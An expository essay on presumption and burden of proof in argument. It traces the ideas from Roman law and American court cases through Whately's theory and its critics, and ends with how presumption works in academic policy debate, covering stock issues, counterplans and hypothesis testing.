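# Presumption and burden of proof in argumentation theory from Whately to Walton

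## What a presumption and a burden of proof are

Burden of proof and presumption are linked ideas about who has to argue when people disagree. A party with the burden of proof must support a claim with reasons or give it up. A claim has a presumption in its favor when people should accept it until someone brings sufficient reason against it. Legal theorists have worked with both ideas since the Middle Ages. Scholars began to study their use outside the law, in politics, science, religion and private conversation, only in the nineteenth century, according to the anthology *Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* (2019). That study now belongs mostly to argumentation theory, which examines how people argue and how they should.

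The effect of a burden is easiest to see when the evidence is evenly balanced. In 1997 the parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities and speech-language impairments, asked the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, to give him a place. American law requires a school district to write an "individualized education program" for each disabled child, and the county's program offered Brian a place in either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes and more intensive services, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked an administrative law judge to make the county pay for it.

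In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute between parents and a county, the judge who first heard the case took three days of evidence and found it close. Education Week (2005) reported that he thought he could decide only by settling which side had to prove its case. He held that the parents did, so the county won. A federal court then ruled that the county bore the burden. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence truly in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. His view of the evidence had hardly changed, but shifting the burden to the county reversed the result. The U.S. Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones asking for relief.

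### The basic terms

The default is the position that stands if neither side argues successfully. At the first hearing, the default was that the county's program was good enough, but at the second it was that the program was not good enough unless the county could show otherwise. The side with the burden of proof loses if neither side succeeds, so the default is the other side's position.

A presumption often gives a claim this favored position partway through a dispute. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) gives the example of a missing person. Once someone has shown that a man disappeared without explanation and that nobody has heard from him for more than seven years, a court may presume that he is dead, even without a body. If he turns up alive, the presumption no longer holds. Philosophers call such a conclusion defeasible, meaning that it holds for now but new information can overturn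 it.

Richard Whately, the archbishop whose *Elements of Rhetoric* brought the terms "presumption" and "burden of proof" into the study of argument, held that a claim with a presumption in its favor stands until an opponent overturns it. Some presumptions do rest on probability, but he denied that the word means the claim is probably true. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define presumption similarly, as a status that puts the burden of proof on anyone who would reject the claim.

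The standard of proof is how much it takes to discharge a burden. Walton lists three standards that American courts recognize: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard determines how often the burden decides the outcome. Under a preponderance standard it rarely does, because, as the Supreme Court remarked in Brian's case, very few disputes end in an exact tie. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each standard could be written as a number, with anything above 0.5 meeting the lowest and 0.95 needed for the highest. Under the lowest standard, the burden settles only the cases at exactly 0.5. Under the highest, it also settles every case between 0.5 and 0.95, where the claim fails even though it has more support than its denial.

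A prima facie case is strong enough to stand if the other side does not answer it, though an answer may defeat it. A customer who shows a signed receipt for a coat has a prima facie case against a shop that cannot find the coat, but the shop may still have a good reply.

### From Rome to the common law

Lawyers usually trace the burden of proof (*onus probandi*) to a sentence by the jurist Paulus in *Digest* XXII, 3, 2: "Ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat" (proof falls to the one who affirms, not the one who denies). The later maxim "he who asserts must prove" states the same rule.

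The Roman rule puts the burden of proof on whoever affirms something, even if that is the defendant. In the translation by Scott (1932), *The Digest or Pandects*, the jurist Celsus considers a man who sues for money and a defendant who replies that he has already paid. The defendant has to prove the payment because he is now the one making the affirmation. Ulpian, another jurist in the collection, states more generally that a defendant who pleads an exception takes on the plaintiff's part and must prove the exception as a plaintiff would prove a claim.

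Whether the Romans had a burden of proof in the modern sense is open to dispute. Nieva-Fenoll (2022), in *Requiem for the Burden of Proof*, argues that they had only the maxim. Roman judges weighed evidence freely, and on this reading the jurists were advising them about which party was likely to have proof of what. Medieval lawyers then turned the advice into a fixed procedure. Each litigant listed factual assertions and had to offer proof of them before the court took any evidence, and a plaintiff who offered none could lose immediately. The court then decided mostly by adding up the proofs. Two witnesses made a full proof, as did a public document, and a private document counted as about half of one.

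Nieva-Fenoll concludes that the burden of proof lost its purpose when judges went back to weighing evidence freely in the nineteenth century. The history may well be right, but the conclusion is harder to accept. The judge in Brian Schaffer's case was free to weigh all the evidence, found it evenly balanced, and still had to rule for one side.

Common-law courts had a different problem, because they used "burden of proof" to mean two things. One is the burden of persuasion, which makes a party lose the issue if the evidence at the end does not meet the standard. The other is the burden of production, the duty to bring enough evidence for the issue to be considered at all. In 1833 Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, tried to distinguish them. Suppose a plaintiff must show that a driver was careless. She starts with both burdens. If she makes out a prima facie case, the driver has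 to produce some evidence in reply. But the burden of persuasion stays with her throughout, and if the jurors cannot decide, she loses. On Shaw's account, the burden of persuasion could move only if the defendant raised a separate defense.

Other courts went on using one phrase for both, and the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer was still complaining about it in 1898. The difference can decide whether someone receives benefits, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, applied for disability benefits for black lung disease. He won under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which favored the claimant if the evidence was evenly balanced. But a 1946 federal statute put "the burden of proof" on the party seeking an order. The department argued that the phrase meant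 only the burden of production, which would have allowed its rule to stand. The Court held that by 1946 the phrase ordinarily meant the burden of persuasion, so a claimant had to lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

Some legal writers add a third burden, the tactical burden, which is the practical need to answer because one would lose if the argument stopped now. Outside the courtroom, people often confuse such needs with duties.

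### An obligation to give reasons, and a need to

John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, explained the burden of persuasion with an example from outside the courts, which *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes at length. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if convinced that the investment is profitable, so if nobody says anything, M keeps the money and B wins. Wigmore called A's burden the "risk of nonpersuasion".

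A clearly has a problem but may not have an obligation. If A walks away, A loses an investor but has not wronged M or broken any rule of argument.

Kauffeld (1997), in *Commentary on Thomson*, complains that scholars of rhetoric have long conflated two senses of "burden of proof". They say an advocate has a burden of proof when other people may properly demand reasons from that advocate, and also when the audience is attached to its present beliefs and will not change them without reasons. Kauffeld argues that only the first is an obligation.

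Kauffeld's example is a teacher who is helping a student choose a course, though she is not his assigned adviser. She thinks he should take Math 217, but he is strongly inclined toward Art 107. If she wants to change his mind, she had better give him some reasons, and she does offer a mix of arguments and suggestions. To decide whether she owes him those reasons, Kauffeld borrows a test from the philosopher G. J. Warnock, who held that a person has an obligation to act when three conditions all hold: others will foreseeably suffer harm if she does not act, they are counting on her to prevent it, and not acting would make her own words or conduct false.

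The student might well suffer from the wrong choice, so the first condition arguably holds. The second holds only in part, because he may count on her for some help but not to persuade him. The third does not hold. Suppose he asks what Math 217 will do for his career, and she tells him that he knows the answer and should think about it. She has declined to support her view, but she has not said or done anything false.

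Kauffeld allows that Warnock's test may be too narrow, but the example does not depend on it very much. Most people would find the teacher unhelpful at worst, and would not accuse her of failing in a duty to prove. A person can also have a duty to prove without a practical need to persuade. For example, a prosecutor whose jurors have privately decided to convict must still present a case.

The same essay casts doubt on "he who asserts must prove" as a rule for ordinary talk. Suppose a teacher tells her class that, apart from documented emergencies, she has never taken fewer than ten points off a late paper. She ought to have grounds for saying so, but if a student asks how the class can know this is true, she may properly answer "Believe me." The obligation to have evidence is different from the obligation to produce it on demand, and Kauffeld sees no reason to think that every assertion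 carries the second. A homeowner who tells an obnoxious guest "This is my home; you are to leave" has also asserted something, but the guest cannot insist on proof of ownership before leaving.

According to Godden and Walton, the British logician Alfred Sidgwick argued in 1884 that outside special institutions, no authority decides where the burden of proof lies and nobody is penalized for misplacing it. The only result is that the assertion goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced. Sidgwick saw a request for proof as a request for a favor. His view is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to apply the legal idea to everyday argument. Godden and Walton take it as a demand that theorists find rules that bind people who have never agreed to any, not as proof that everyday arguers have no burdens. Much of the later theory is an attempt to find such rules.

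### Doubting a claim and asserting its opposite

Wigmore's B succeeds as long as M remains in doubt, and need not show that the investment would lose money. Walton calls a dispute of this kind, in which one side has to prove a thesis and the other only questions it, weakly opposed. In a strongly opposed dispute, each side has to prove the negation of the other's thesis. Other theorists call these non-mixed and mixed differences of opinion, respectively. If B tells M that the property is certain to lose value, the dispute becomes strongly opposed, and B has to prove that claim.

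In Walton's terms, people slide without noticing from not being committed to a proposition to being committed to its opposite. Logic textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and generally list it as a fallacy, but Walton thinks it is sometimes reasonable, and that the burden of proof often explains when. A customer says she left a dress at the dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner's books show no dress. The judge reasonably rules for the cleaner, because the customer had to prove that she handed the dress over. If she had argued that she must have left it because the cleaner could not prove she didn't, she would also have been arguing from a lack of proof, but badly, because she would have been trying to avoid her own burden.

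Even the good argument only entitles the judge to dismiss the claim. It does not show that the cleaner never received the dress, and a judge could rule for the cleaner while suspecting otherwise. Sometimes, though, missing evidence is evidence against a claim. Walton also imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no sign that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. We can tentatively conclude that he is not one, because a thorough search would probably have found something. That conclusion depends on the quality of the search, whereas the ruling for the cleaner depends on who had the burden of proof.

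### Four questions for any account

Everyone in Brian Schaffer's case recognized that the burden of proof mattered, but they disagreed about who should bear it. The Supreme Court majority started from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs must prove their claims. It quoted a treatise on evidence that gives one reason for the rule, which is that plaintiffs generally want to change the present state of affairs. In Brian's case it was not obvious what that state was, because he had been in private school since before kindergarten. Justice Stevens joined the majority partly because he thought courts should presume that school officials do their jobs properly. The parents argued that the county should bear the burden because it knew more about the facts. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that policy, convenience and fairness can justify departing from the ordinary rule.

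Godden and Walton compare theories of presumption by asking about a presumption's nature, function, foundation and force. Slightly different questions suit a comparison of how defaults work, and Paulus answers all of them in a ruling that takes a few lines in Scott's translation. The ruling concerns a man who has paid someone money and wants it back, saying he never owed it.

- What sets the default? The payment does. The person who received the money keeps it unless the payer proves his case.
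- What justifies the default? Paulus observes that people are not so careless as to throw their money away on debts they do not owe.
- What moves the burden to the other side? It moves if the payer is a minor, say, or a farmer with no experience of business, and also if the recipient began by denying that any money had arrived and the payer then proved that it had. The recipient must now prove the debt.
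- What defeats the presumption? The payer can show that the recipient defrauded him, or that he had a good excuse for his mistake.

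## Whately's presumption in favor of existing institutions

Paulus's ruling set the default for one kind of lawsuit, but Richard Whately wanted a principle for argument in general, and he looked for it in what already exists. In *Elements of Rhetoric* he defines a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that one side already holds its position, as an army might, and the other side has to dislodge it.

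For Whately, a side can have the presumption in its favor whether or not it is right. When the law presumes a prisoner innocent, he explains, this means only that the accusers have to prove their charges, and that until they do, nobody may treat the prisoner as a criminal or call on him to prove his innocence. The court does not take his innocence for granted, or it would have to release him at once. Nor does the law suppose that he is more likely innocent than guilty, or that most people who come to trial are innocent. Even if the police in a town arrested only guilty people, the court would still owe each of them the presumption.

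Whately treats property the same way. A man living in a house may stay there until a rival establishes a claim to it, and he need not prove his title first.

### From the courtroom to the church

Whately's critics mostly accept these legal examples but object to his next step, a presumption in favor of every existing institution. Whately is willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, but he says the burden of proof still falls on the reformer because "a change is not a good in itself", and anyone who demands one should show cause for it.

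The reformer has to show an actual inconvenience and, in fairness, should also show that a change for the better is possible. A critic who proves that the parish school is cold and its teaching poor has not met the burden if nobody can think of a better school that the parish could run. Teachers of academic debate later turned demands like these into "stock issues", the points that an advocate of change has to prove.

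Whately extends the idea to opinions with a presumption against paradox, by which he means any claim contrary to prevailing opinion, not a contradiction. People need not give up what they believe until someone shows them a reason to. But he dislikes the use of "paradox" as an insult. He thinks a paradox deserves no attention if it is unsupported, but is all the more important if true, because few people know it.

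His main example is Christianity. When a Jewish peasant first claimed to be the promised deliverer, nobody had to believe him until he gave them reason to. By Whately's time the burden of proof had reversed. Christianity existed, so those who denied its divine origin had to suggest a conceivable way human beings could have produced it, though they did not have to prove that it arose that way. Whately adds that if the Gospel miracles never happened, the success of the religion against all opposition would be a greater miracle. That is an argument that Christianity is true, and it would need its own defense because it does not follow from the fact that Christianity was already established.

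Whately applies the rule to the Reformation. The reformers owed reasons for everything they changed but not for what they left alone, such as infant baptism. He therefore criticizes the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker for setting out to prove that the office of bishop went back to the apostles, as if Hooker were proposing to introduce it. Bishops had existed for many ages, so their opponents had to say when the office had begun.

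Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, suspects that Whately built the whole system to justify his own religious beliefs. Whately grants infant baptism and bishops a presumption because they are old. Yet he puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends purgatory by appealing to tradition, because he thinks we should expect to find every essential doctrine distinctly declared in Scripture. Walker replies that many theologians had treated tradition as an authority since the seventh century, so it deserved a presumption too if age is the test. Infant baptism would lose its presumption if the test were Scripture, because neither Christ nor the apostles commanded it.

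This objection is serious and reaches beyond theology, because what counts as existing depends on the date from which one measures. In 1500, purgatory was the established doctrine and the Reformation was the change, but purgatory may itself have been a change from what the apostles taught. A defender could say that Whately always measures from the apostles and treats long use as a sign that a practice goes back that far, but a believer in purgatory could also point to long use.

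Whately recognizes that a presumption may lie on different sides for different people. He says that an Anglican and a Presbyterian each have a presumption in favor of the church they already belong to, and that neither should leave it without sufficient reason. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to change churches, but it doesn't help when the two are arguing about which church has the better form of government, because each has a presumption on his side and so neither has to argue first.

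### The fort and the open field

Whately thinks people often give up a presumption that favors them. He compares them to troops who could defend a fortress against any attack but, unaware of their advantage, march out to fight in the open and are driven back. He adds that even troops strong enough to attack should keep the fortress.

Whately asks the reader to imagine facing an unsupported accusation. The natural reply is to deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If the accused man instead collects every circumstance that suggests he is innocent, his evidence will probably fall well short of certainty, and people may begin to wonder why he is trying so hard. He has let them forget that the accusation had no evidence behind it. Whately says he may still offer favorable evidence, but should make clear that it is more than anyone can fairly demand.

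Relying on the presumption has a drawback, though. A man who grows up in a Christian country may never ask why he should accept Christianity, because everyone around him does. He starts to think about it only when he meets objections, which strike him forcibly because they are new. He then tries to answer them all, and supposes that he must give up his religion if he cannot. Whately calls this unwise, because a true belief may face objections that are hard to answer. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to both a plenum (space completely full of matter) and a vacuum, though one of them must be true. Whately thinks the man should have begun with the direct arguments for his belief.

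When Christianity was first preached, the presumption was against it, so its hearers began by asking on what grounds they should accept it. Whately thought that Polynesian converts in his own day did the same, and were Christians "on a much more rational and deliberate conviction" than many people in England. Although a presumption helps a speaker avoid losing an argument, someone who has had to carry the burden of proof is more likely to know why he believes what he does.

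### How one presumption answers another

Whately also explains how a speaker who starts with the burden of proof can shift it to the other side without producing evidence about the case. Suppose a town forbids shops to open on Sundays, and a grocer asks the council to lift the ban. The council answers that there is a presumption against every change, so the grocer must give his reasons.

The grocer can grant the presumption in favor of the existing ban and set against it another of Whately's presumptions. Whately holds that every restriction is in itself an evil, so there is a presumption in favor of removing it unless somebody shows that it prevents a greater evil. The grocer does not have to show that the ban has inconvenienced any customer. If the ban is unnecessary, that is reason enough to abolish it, and the council now has to prove that it is necessary. If the council shows that shop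 workers would otherwise have no day of rest, it has met its burden and the grocer needs a new argument.

The grocer's proposal to allow Sunday trading had a presumption against it because it was a change, and one in its favor because it removed a restriction. The burden of proof therefore moves before anyone has learned anything about Sunday trading. Whately would have met such proposals in politics. *Presumption and burden of proof in Whately's speech* examines his 1833 speech in Parliament on a bill to repeal the civil disabilities of Jews. Repeal faced a presumption against it because the laws that kept Jews out of public life were existing institutions, but it also had a presumption in its favor because those laws were restrictions.

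Whately says that presumptions differ in strength, but as Godden and Walton point out, he offers only common sense for comparing them. A slightly better argument can be made for his view that the presumption against restrictions outweighs the presumption against change. The presumption against change rests on the thought that change is not good in itself and therefore needs a reason. A restriction is bad in itself, and that is a reason to remove it. So the grocer has given the council the reason it asked for, although a very general one.

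That answer works only if everyone agrees about who is under a restriction. A ban on burning rubbish restricts a householder who wants a bonfire. Lifting it may force his neighbor to keep her windows shut all summer, which she could fairly call a restriction too. Each can then claim the presumption, and each will probably think common sense supports the claim.

### Deference to experts

Whately added the discussion of presumption in the book's third edition, in 1830, two years after the first edition and a year before he became Archbishop of Dublin. The fifth edition, of 1836, includes the fort analogy, the reply about restrictions and the warning about untested belief. He added the passages on authority in the seventh and last edition, of 1846. *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (Hansen, 2006) counts 14 paragraphs on authority among the final version's 52 on presumption and burden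 of proof.

Whately says that a person, body or book has authority, in the strict sense, when there is a presumption in favor of its decisions. Deference is the habit of recognizing that presumption. In his *Elements of Logic*, he had already distinguished this kind of authority from a magistrate's. A magistrate either has a right to be obeyed or does not, but a claim to deference can range in weight from infallibility "down to the faintest presumption".

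Deference also differs from agreement. A patient who defers to her doctor holds an opinion mainly because the doctor does, while one who agrees has her own reasons and would hold the same opinion even if the doctor did not. Hansen collects the causes of deference that Whately noticed, many of which have little to do with knowledge. We may defer to people because they argue vigorously, have a soothing manner, defer to us, or never defer to us. Some readers will defer only to the ancients. Whately thought deference ought to depend on judgment but saw that it usually depends on feeling.

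Whately does allow a fair presumption in favor of the most eminent people in a field on questions in that field, such as physicians on a medical question. But he also raises two presumptions against them. They are likely to be jealous of anyone who claims to have discovered something they did not know, especially if it would replace much of what they have learned and taught. They also tend to favor whatever makes them look most superior to the uninitiated.

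Suppose a midwife reports that a cheap treatment works, and the leading physicians reject it. Their eminence puts the burden of proof on her, but she can shift it to them by answering that the treatment would make much of their training useless. Hansen finds no reply to such counter-presumptions in Whately and is left with the impression that the learned always have the burden, which he calls perplexing. Whately's own conclusion, which Godden and Walton quote, is less extreme. He says the presumption against experts has "often as much weight as the other, and sometimes more". When the presumptions for and against the experts weigh the same, neither side has the presumption, and Whately has not told us who must argue. This conflicts with his promise that a moderate portion of common sense would show anyone who considered the question where the presumption lay.

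### Habits of an audience or duties of a speaker

A dispute about what Whately meant centers on his additions of 1846. Douglas Ehninger, who edited the modern reprint, and J. Michael Sproule, who compared the editions, both thought that Whately's view of presumption became more psychological as he revised. Sproule described a shift from a chiefly legal theory to an essentially psychological one. On this reading, an audience's habits and attachments can create a presumption, an idea that Gary Cronkhite later developed for debate. Godden and Walton largely accept this reading and criticize Whately for it, because a theory of how people ought to argue needs more than facts about what audiences are inclined to believe.

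Kauffeld disagrees with Sproule. He distinguishes an obligation to give reasons from a practical need to give them, partly to defend Whately, who on his reading meant the obligation. Sproule's evidence includes Whately's passage on the excitement of new objections, which Sproule takes to describe a psychological counter-presumption. Kauffeld answers that Whately never calls this excitement a presumption, and that it distracts the believer from a presumption he already has. Kauffeld reads the passages on deference the same way, as warnings about feelings that can lead people to misjudge where a presumption lies.

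Kauffeld admits that Whately's wording is sometimes imprecise. Whately writes that "no one is called on" to defend an existing institution, which is plainly false unless he means that no one is fairly called on. His remark that people "are not to be expected" to abandon a prevailing belief could be either a prediction or a judgment about fairness. If deference is a habitual presumption, then "presumption" must sometimes refer to a state of mind.

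Even so, Kauffeld's argument is stronger. Whately tells speakers to point out the presumption to hearers who have overlooked it and warns them not to let it be forgotten. Neither piece of advice would make sense if the presumption were whatever the hearers were inclined to think. A defendant, for example, keeps the presumption of innocence even if the jury dislikes him. Walker's advice that speakers find the presumption by studying their audience therefore relies on a different theory from Whately's.

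Studying the audience can still be useful. In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent?*, Foust (2025) applies Whately to the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the U.S. Supreme Court, where Christine Blasey Ford testified that he had sexually assaulted her when they were both minors. President Trump complained that the standard had become guilty until proven innocent. The presumption of innocence belongs to criminal trials, and it was unclear whether it also applied to a confirmation hearing. Foust argues that both parties failed to acknowledge that there were several competing presumptions or to justify preferring their own. Doing so would have helped them understand each other better, but they would still have had to decide which presumption the senators should apply.

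### Who lays down the presumptions?

A criminal court has rules about what to presume and judges who enforce them. Alfred Sidgwick complained that everyday argument has no such authority, and his complaint applies to presumptions as well as to burdens of proof. He also suspected that a presumption in favor of existing policies and beliefs might be just an appeal to popularity, the fallacy of treating a view as correct because most people hold it.

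Whately has a good answer to the charge that he appeals to popularity. He says that a person who wants others to give up a prevailing opinion should argue for the change first. He does not conclude that the opinion is true, or even probably true.

Sidgwick's point about authority is harder to answer. Whately can at least offer reasons where he has no rules. He says it is a hardship to make a man prove that there is no ground for any accusation against him, and one can see the force of that without a judge. But the reasons differ from case to case. In a later paper, *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption With Special Attention To Veracity* (2002), Kauffeld finds Whately appealing to fairness, eminence, a person's record of good judgment and the agreement of a council, without explaining what these have in common. So Whately can justify some particular presumptions to someone who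 has never agreed to them, but he has not shown that existing institutions as such deserve one.

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) comes close to Sidgwick's view. It argues that one-sided burdens belong naturally in law and formal debate, and that in most reasoned discussion everybody has to support the claims they make. Whately could accept much of this, because his presumption protects less than people often suppose. Kauffeld illustrates it with a country whose established policy is a ban on testing nuclear weapons. On Whately's principles, the citizens may presume that the ban is satisfactory until someone shows that it should be lifted, but not that it is the best policy or even probably the best. A minister who announces that no better policy is possible is making a separate claim, which the presumption does not support.

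In his 1980 essay on the liberal and the conservative presumption, G. Thomas Goodnight attacks Whately's reason for favoring institutions. A liberal presumption favors change. Whately says that change is not a good in itself, but the same is true of leaving things as they are. If a dam has begun to crack, leaving it alone is at least as dangerous as draining the lake. Kauffeld lists Goodnight among those who would assign presumptions according to risk and to which errors would do the least harm.

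Whately's defender can reply that change is usually disruptive, because people have arranged their lives around the existing institution, and that the institution has at least shown it can work. These are sensible reasons for caution in ordinary cases, but they depend on harms and risks, which can also favor change, as the cracked dam shows. Whately in effect conceded this when he let the evil of a restriction outweigh the presumption against change.

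In *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992), Richard Gaskins argues that public debate has reversed Whately's presumption, so that people now presume that institutions fail. A hospital would then have to prove that it treats patients properly before any critic had shown otherwise. If presumptions are the habits of an audience, public distrust is enough to put the burden on the hospital. If they concern what people may fairly demand, distrust alone is not enough, though a record of neglected patients might be, much as the known biases of experts can weaken the presumption in their favor.

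Gaskins also worries about disputes in which each side can choose a presumption that lets it win whenever the other lacks proof. Klass and Faigenbaum, in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, illustrate the tactic with a dispute over land. The claimant argues that because his opponent cannot conclusively prove a right to the land, the presumption should favor whoever can make better use of it, which he says is himself. According to Klass and Faigenbaum, Gaskins holds that such arguments leave the parties more polarized.

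Under Whately's rule about possession, the occupant keeps the land until a claimant establishes a better title. Whately gives institutions similar protection by requiring reformers to show that improvement is possible. For example, a critic who shows only that a hospital cannot prove its worth has not shown that closing it would leave the patients better off. But both rules work only when the parties agree about who was there first, and the parties to the dispute over purgatory disagreed about that.

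## The affirmative's burden in academic policy debate

In American academic debate, the organizers decide in advance which side is asking for a change by choosing a resolution, such as "The city should make its buses free." This mostly avoids the problem in the dispute over purgatory, which had no umpire to rule on which doctrine came first. The affirmative team supports the resolution, and the negative team opposes it. After a fixed series of speeches, a judge must vote for one team.

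In policy debate, teams argue over the same resolution for a whole year, and coaches and students spend months on its wording. Rutledge (2000) notes in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo* that the resolution nearly always calls for a significant change in present policy. So the affirmative is in the position of Whately's reformer, and the negative wins if the affirmative does not prove its case.

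### The stock issues

Debate teachers ask more of the affirmative than Whately asked of his reformer. In *Inherency, Strategy and Academic Debate*, Bates lists the usual stock issues as topicality, harm, inherency and solvency. Topicality concerns only whether the affirmative's plan falls under the resolution. Rutledge reports that coaches also teach cost, the requirement that the plan's advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

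Suppose the affirmative defends free buses in a city that charges two dollars a ride. The harm it claims is that poor patients miss appointments at the public clinic because they cannot pay the fare. The negative may reply that few patients miss appointments, or that most who do miss them for other reasons.

To prove inherency, the affirmative has to explain why the city will not cure the harm without the plan. A structural barrier is a law, treaty, court ruling or order that blocks the remedy. For example, the city charter might require the bus agency to raise a third of its budget from fares, so that nobody could abolish fares without amending the charter. Bates also counts gaps as structural. The city might already give free passes to pensioners but not to poor people of working age, even though no law forbids giving them passes too.

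An attitudinal barrier is a settled belief or feeling that keeps people from acting. The council may be free to abolish fares but believe that riders ought to pay their own way. *The Practical Importance of Inherency Analysis for Public Advocates* (Olson, 2008) discusses such a barrier in American schooling, where people think of education mainly as a good for the individual rather than for society. As Bates says, structural barriers are easier to prove because one can point to the law, while attitudes may change.

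The negative can answer with a minor repair. Perhaps the city already sells a half-price pass that most eligible people have never heard of, and could mail it to them. If that would get the patients to the clinic, free buses are unnecessary.

The affirmative has to show solvency, meaning that its plan would work. Free buses, for example, will not help much if the nearest stop is a mile from the clinic. On cost, the negative might argue that fares pay for the evening service, and that hospital cleaners would have no way home without it.

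A judge who follows the stock-issues view requires the affirmative to win all of these issues. If the negative shows that the council has already voted to abolish fares next year, the affirmative can lose on inherency alone. There is some reason for this strictness, as a medical example shows. Showing that a patient is ill does not justify an operation if the illness will clear up untreated or the operation does not work.

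The affirmative's burden is still heavy. If the four issues were independent and a team had an 80 percent chance of winning each, it would win all four only about 41 percent of the time. In practice the issues are connected, which sometimes helps the affirmative. If the negative argues that the council's vote will cure the harm, it cannot also argue that free buses would cure nothing. And if free buses will end the evening service, they will do so next year under the council's policy too.

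Bates thinks the kind of harm should determine whether such a vote decides the round. If patients miss appointments every week, abolishing fares now prevents a year of missed appointments that the council's policy would not. But if the harm is a single event, such as the clinic closing in three years unless attendance recovers, acting next year may be soon enough. He wants judges to ask whether the present system will act before the harm occurs.

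According to Bates, negatives won national tournaments on inherency alone in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1990s few judges treated it as central. This was partly because affirmatives had begun to claim "existential" inherency, the argument that if a harm exists and nobody has cured it, something must be preventing a cure, even if nobody knows what. Bates objects that somebody is almost always working on the problem already. A simpler objection is that if the harm is enough to prove the barrier, inherency is no longer a separate issue.

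### When the negative has a plan of its own

The negative can offer a counterplan instead of defending the present system. For example, it could propose that the city keep its fares and run more buses past the clinic. The counterplan has to compete with the affirmative's plan, or it gives the judge no reason to reject that plan. The debate theorists Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer held that it competes if the city cannot adopt both, or if adopting both would be worse than adopting the counterplan alone.

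The affirmative may reply with a permutation, a specific way of combining the plan and the counterplan. Edwards gives an example in *Counterplans in Policy Debate* where the plan promotes patents on green technology, the counterplan is a carbon tax, and the affirmative proposes to spend the tax revenue on prizes for green patents. In the bus debate, the affirmative might propose to raise parking charges and pay for both free rides and extra buses.

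Debate theorists have disagreed for decades about who should win when the two plans compete and the judge finds them equally good. Steinberg, in *The Counterplan*, reviewed the textbooks and found only five that discussed presumption directly. All five said that a negative with a counterplan loses presumption. This follows from Whately, because the negative has stopped defending the existing institution, but it doesn't settle who has presumption instead. A 1917 textbook concluded that neither side did, because the round now contained two propositions.

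Other theorists gave presumption to the affirmative when the negative offered a counterplan, by analogy with parliamentary procedure. A motion to substitute one proposal for another fails if the vote is tied, and the assembly returns to the original motion. Harold Wisner gave a practical argument for the same rule: a counterplan surprises the affirmative and wastes much of its opening speech, so the affirmative deserves presumption in return.

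The theorist Nebergall rejected these analogies. Legislators can vote down both proposals and keep the present law, but a debate judge cannot. In court, proof that someone else committed the burglary clears the accused, but proof that extra buses would be good policy does not show that free buses would be bad policy. Nebergall concluded that the affirmative still had to overcome the presumption against its own plan.

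Fourteen of the seventeen textbooks that addressed the question required the counterplan to be better than the plan, and so would give the affirmative the tie. Austin Freeley's textbook took this view until its fourth edition, in 1976, when he accepted an equally good counterplan as enough. His later view better fits the word "should" in a resolution. If extra buses would do as much good as free ones, the city may make its buses free, but it is hard to see why it should.

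*Digging Into the Debate Theory Archives* (2021), a post on the debate coaching site The 3NR, describes a different approach to counterplan debates, in which presumption goes to the proposal that changes less. The negative would then keep the presumption if it proposed a few extra buses and lose it if it proposed a subway.

Lichtman and Rohrer wanted judges to give presumption to the less risky policy. They listed five things to consider: how far each policy departs from present practice, the value of what it disturbs, the condition of the present system, whether the change is reversible, and how good the information is. This is more sensible than counting changes, because a small change can be irreversible and a failing system may not be worth preserving. But a judge who has already counted these risks against the plan should not count them again as a presumption against it. Once the judge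 has weighed them all, a presumption may have little effect on the decision.

### What the judge is deciding

*Stock issues and the structure of argumentative discussions* (2021) distinguishes the standard issues in a field from the decision rule that gives each issue its weight. Judges in policy debate can keep the same issues and change the rule. On the stock-issues view, the affirmative has to pass a series of tests. Two other models gained ground in the 1970s, and each treats presumption differently.

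Bernard Brock and three colleagues proposed in 1973 that judges compare policies as a government analyst might. They saw the status quo as always changing, so the negative could not defend "the present system" without saying what it was and how it would develop. Their example was the American debate over Medicare. The American Medical Association at first denied that any new program was needed. When it began to lose, it backed a rival bill, and the question became which bill was better.

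Under policy comparison, the affirmative can win with a plan that only partly succeeds. Suppose free buses would prevent 300 missed appointments a month, but the resulting service cuts would cause 100 new ones, for a net gain of 200. If appointments are all that matters, the affirmative beats a counterplan that would prevent 150 and loses to one that would prevent 250. Brock and his colleagues granted present policies a slight presumption because any change takes effort, but they did not think this presumption mattered much.

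David Zarefsky's hypothesis-testing model, which he presented in 1976, compares debate to science and treats the resolution like a researcher's hypothesis. The judge presumes the resolution false until the affirmative has defended it against the alternatives, and then votes on whether it is probably true. The vote does not adopt a policy. A counterplan is one more alternative to test, so the negative can offer one without endorsing it or losing the presumption.

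Many judges disliked conditional counterplans of this kind, and one called a counterplan "quite a commitment." Steinberg cites a study of judges at the National Debate Tournament in which only 15.8 percent generally accepted conditional counterplans. The rest were evenly split between accepting them with reservations and generally rejecting them.

Zarefsky places the presumption against the resolution, whatever the status quo. Suppose the organizers had written "The city should keep charging bus fares." Whately would give the affirmative the presumption because fares already exist, but Zarefsky would still give it to the negative. One reason, in Steinberg's account, is that a vote for the resolution commits the judge to a specific policy, while a vote against it leaves the other possibilities open.

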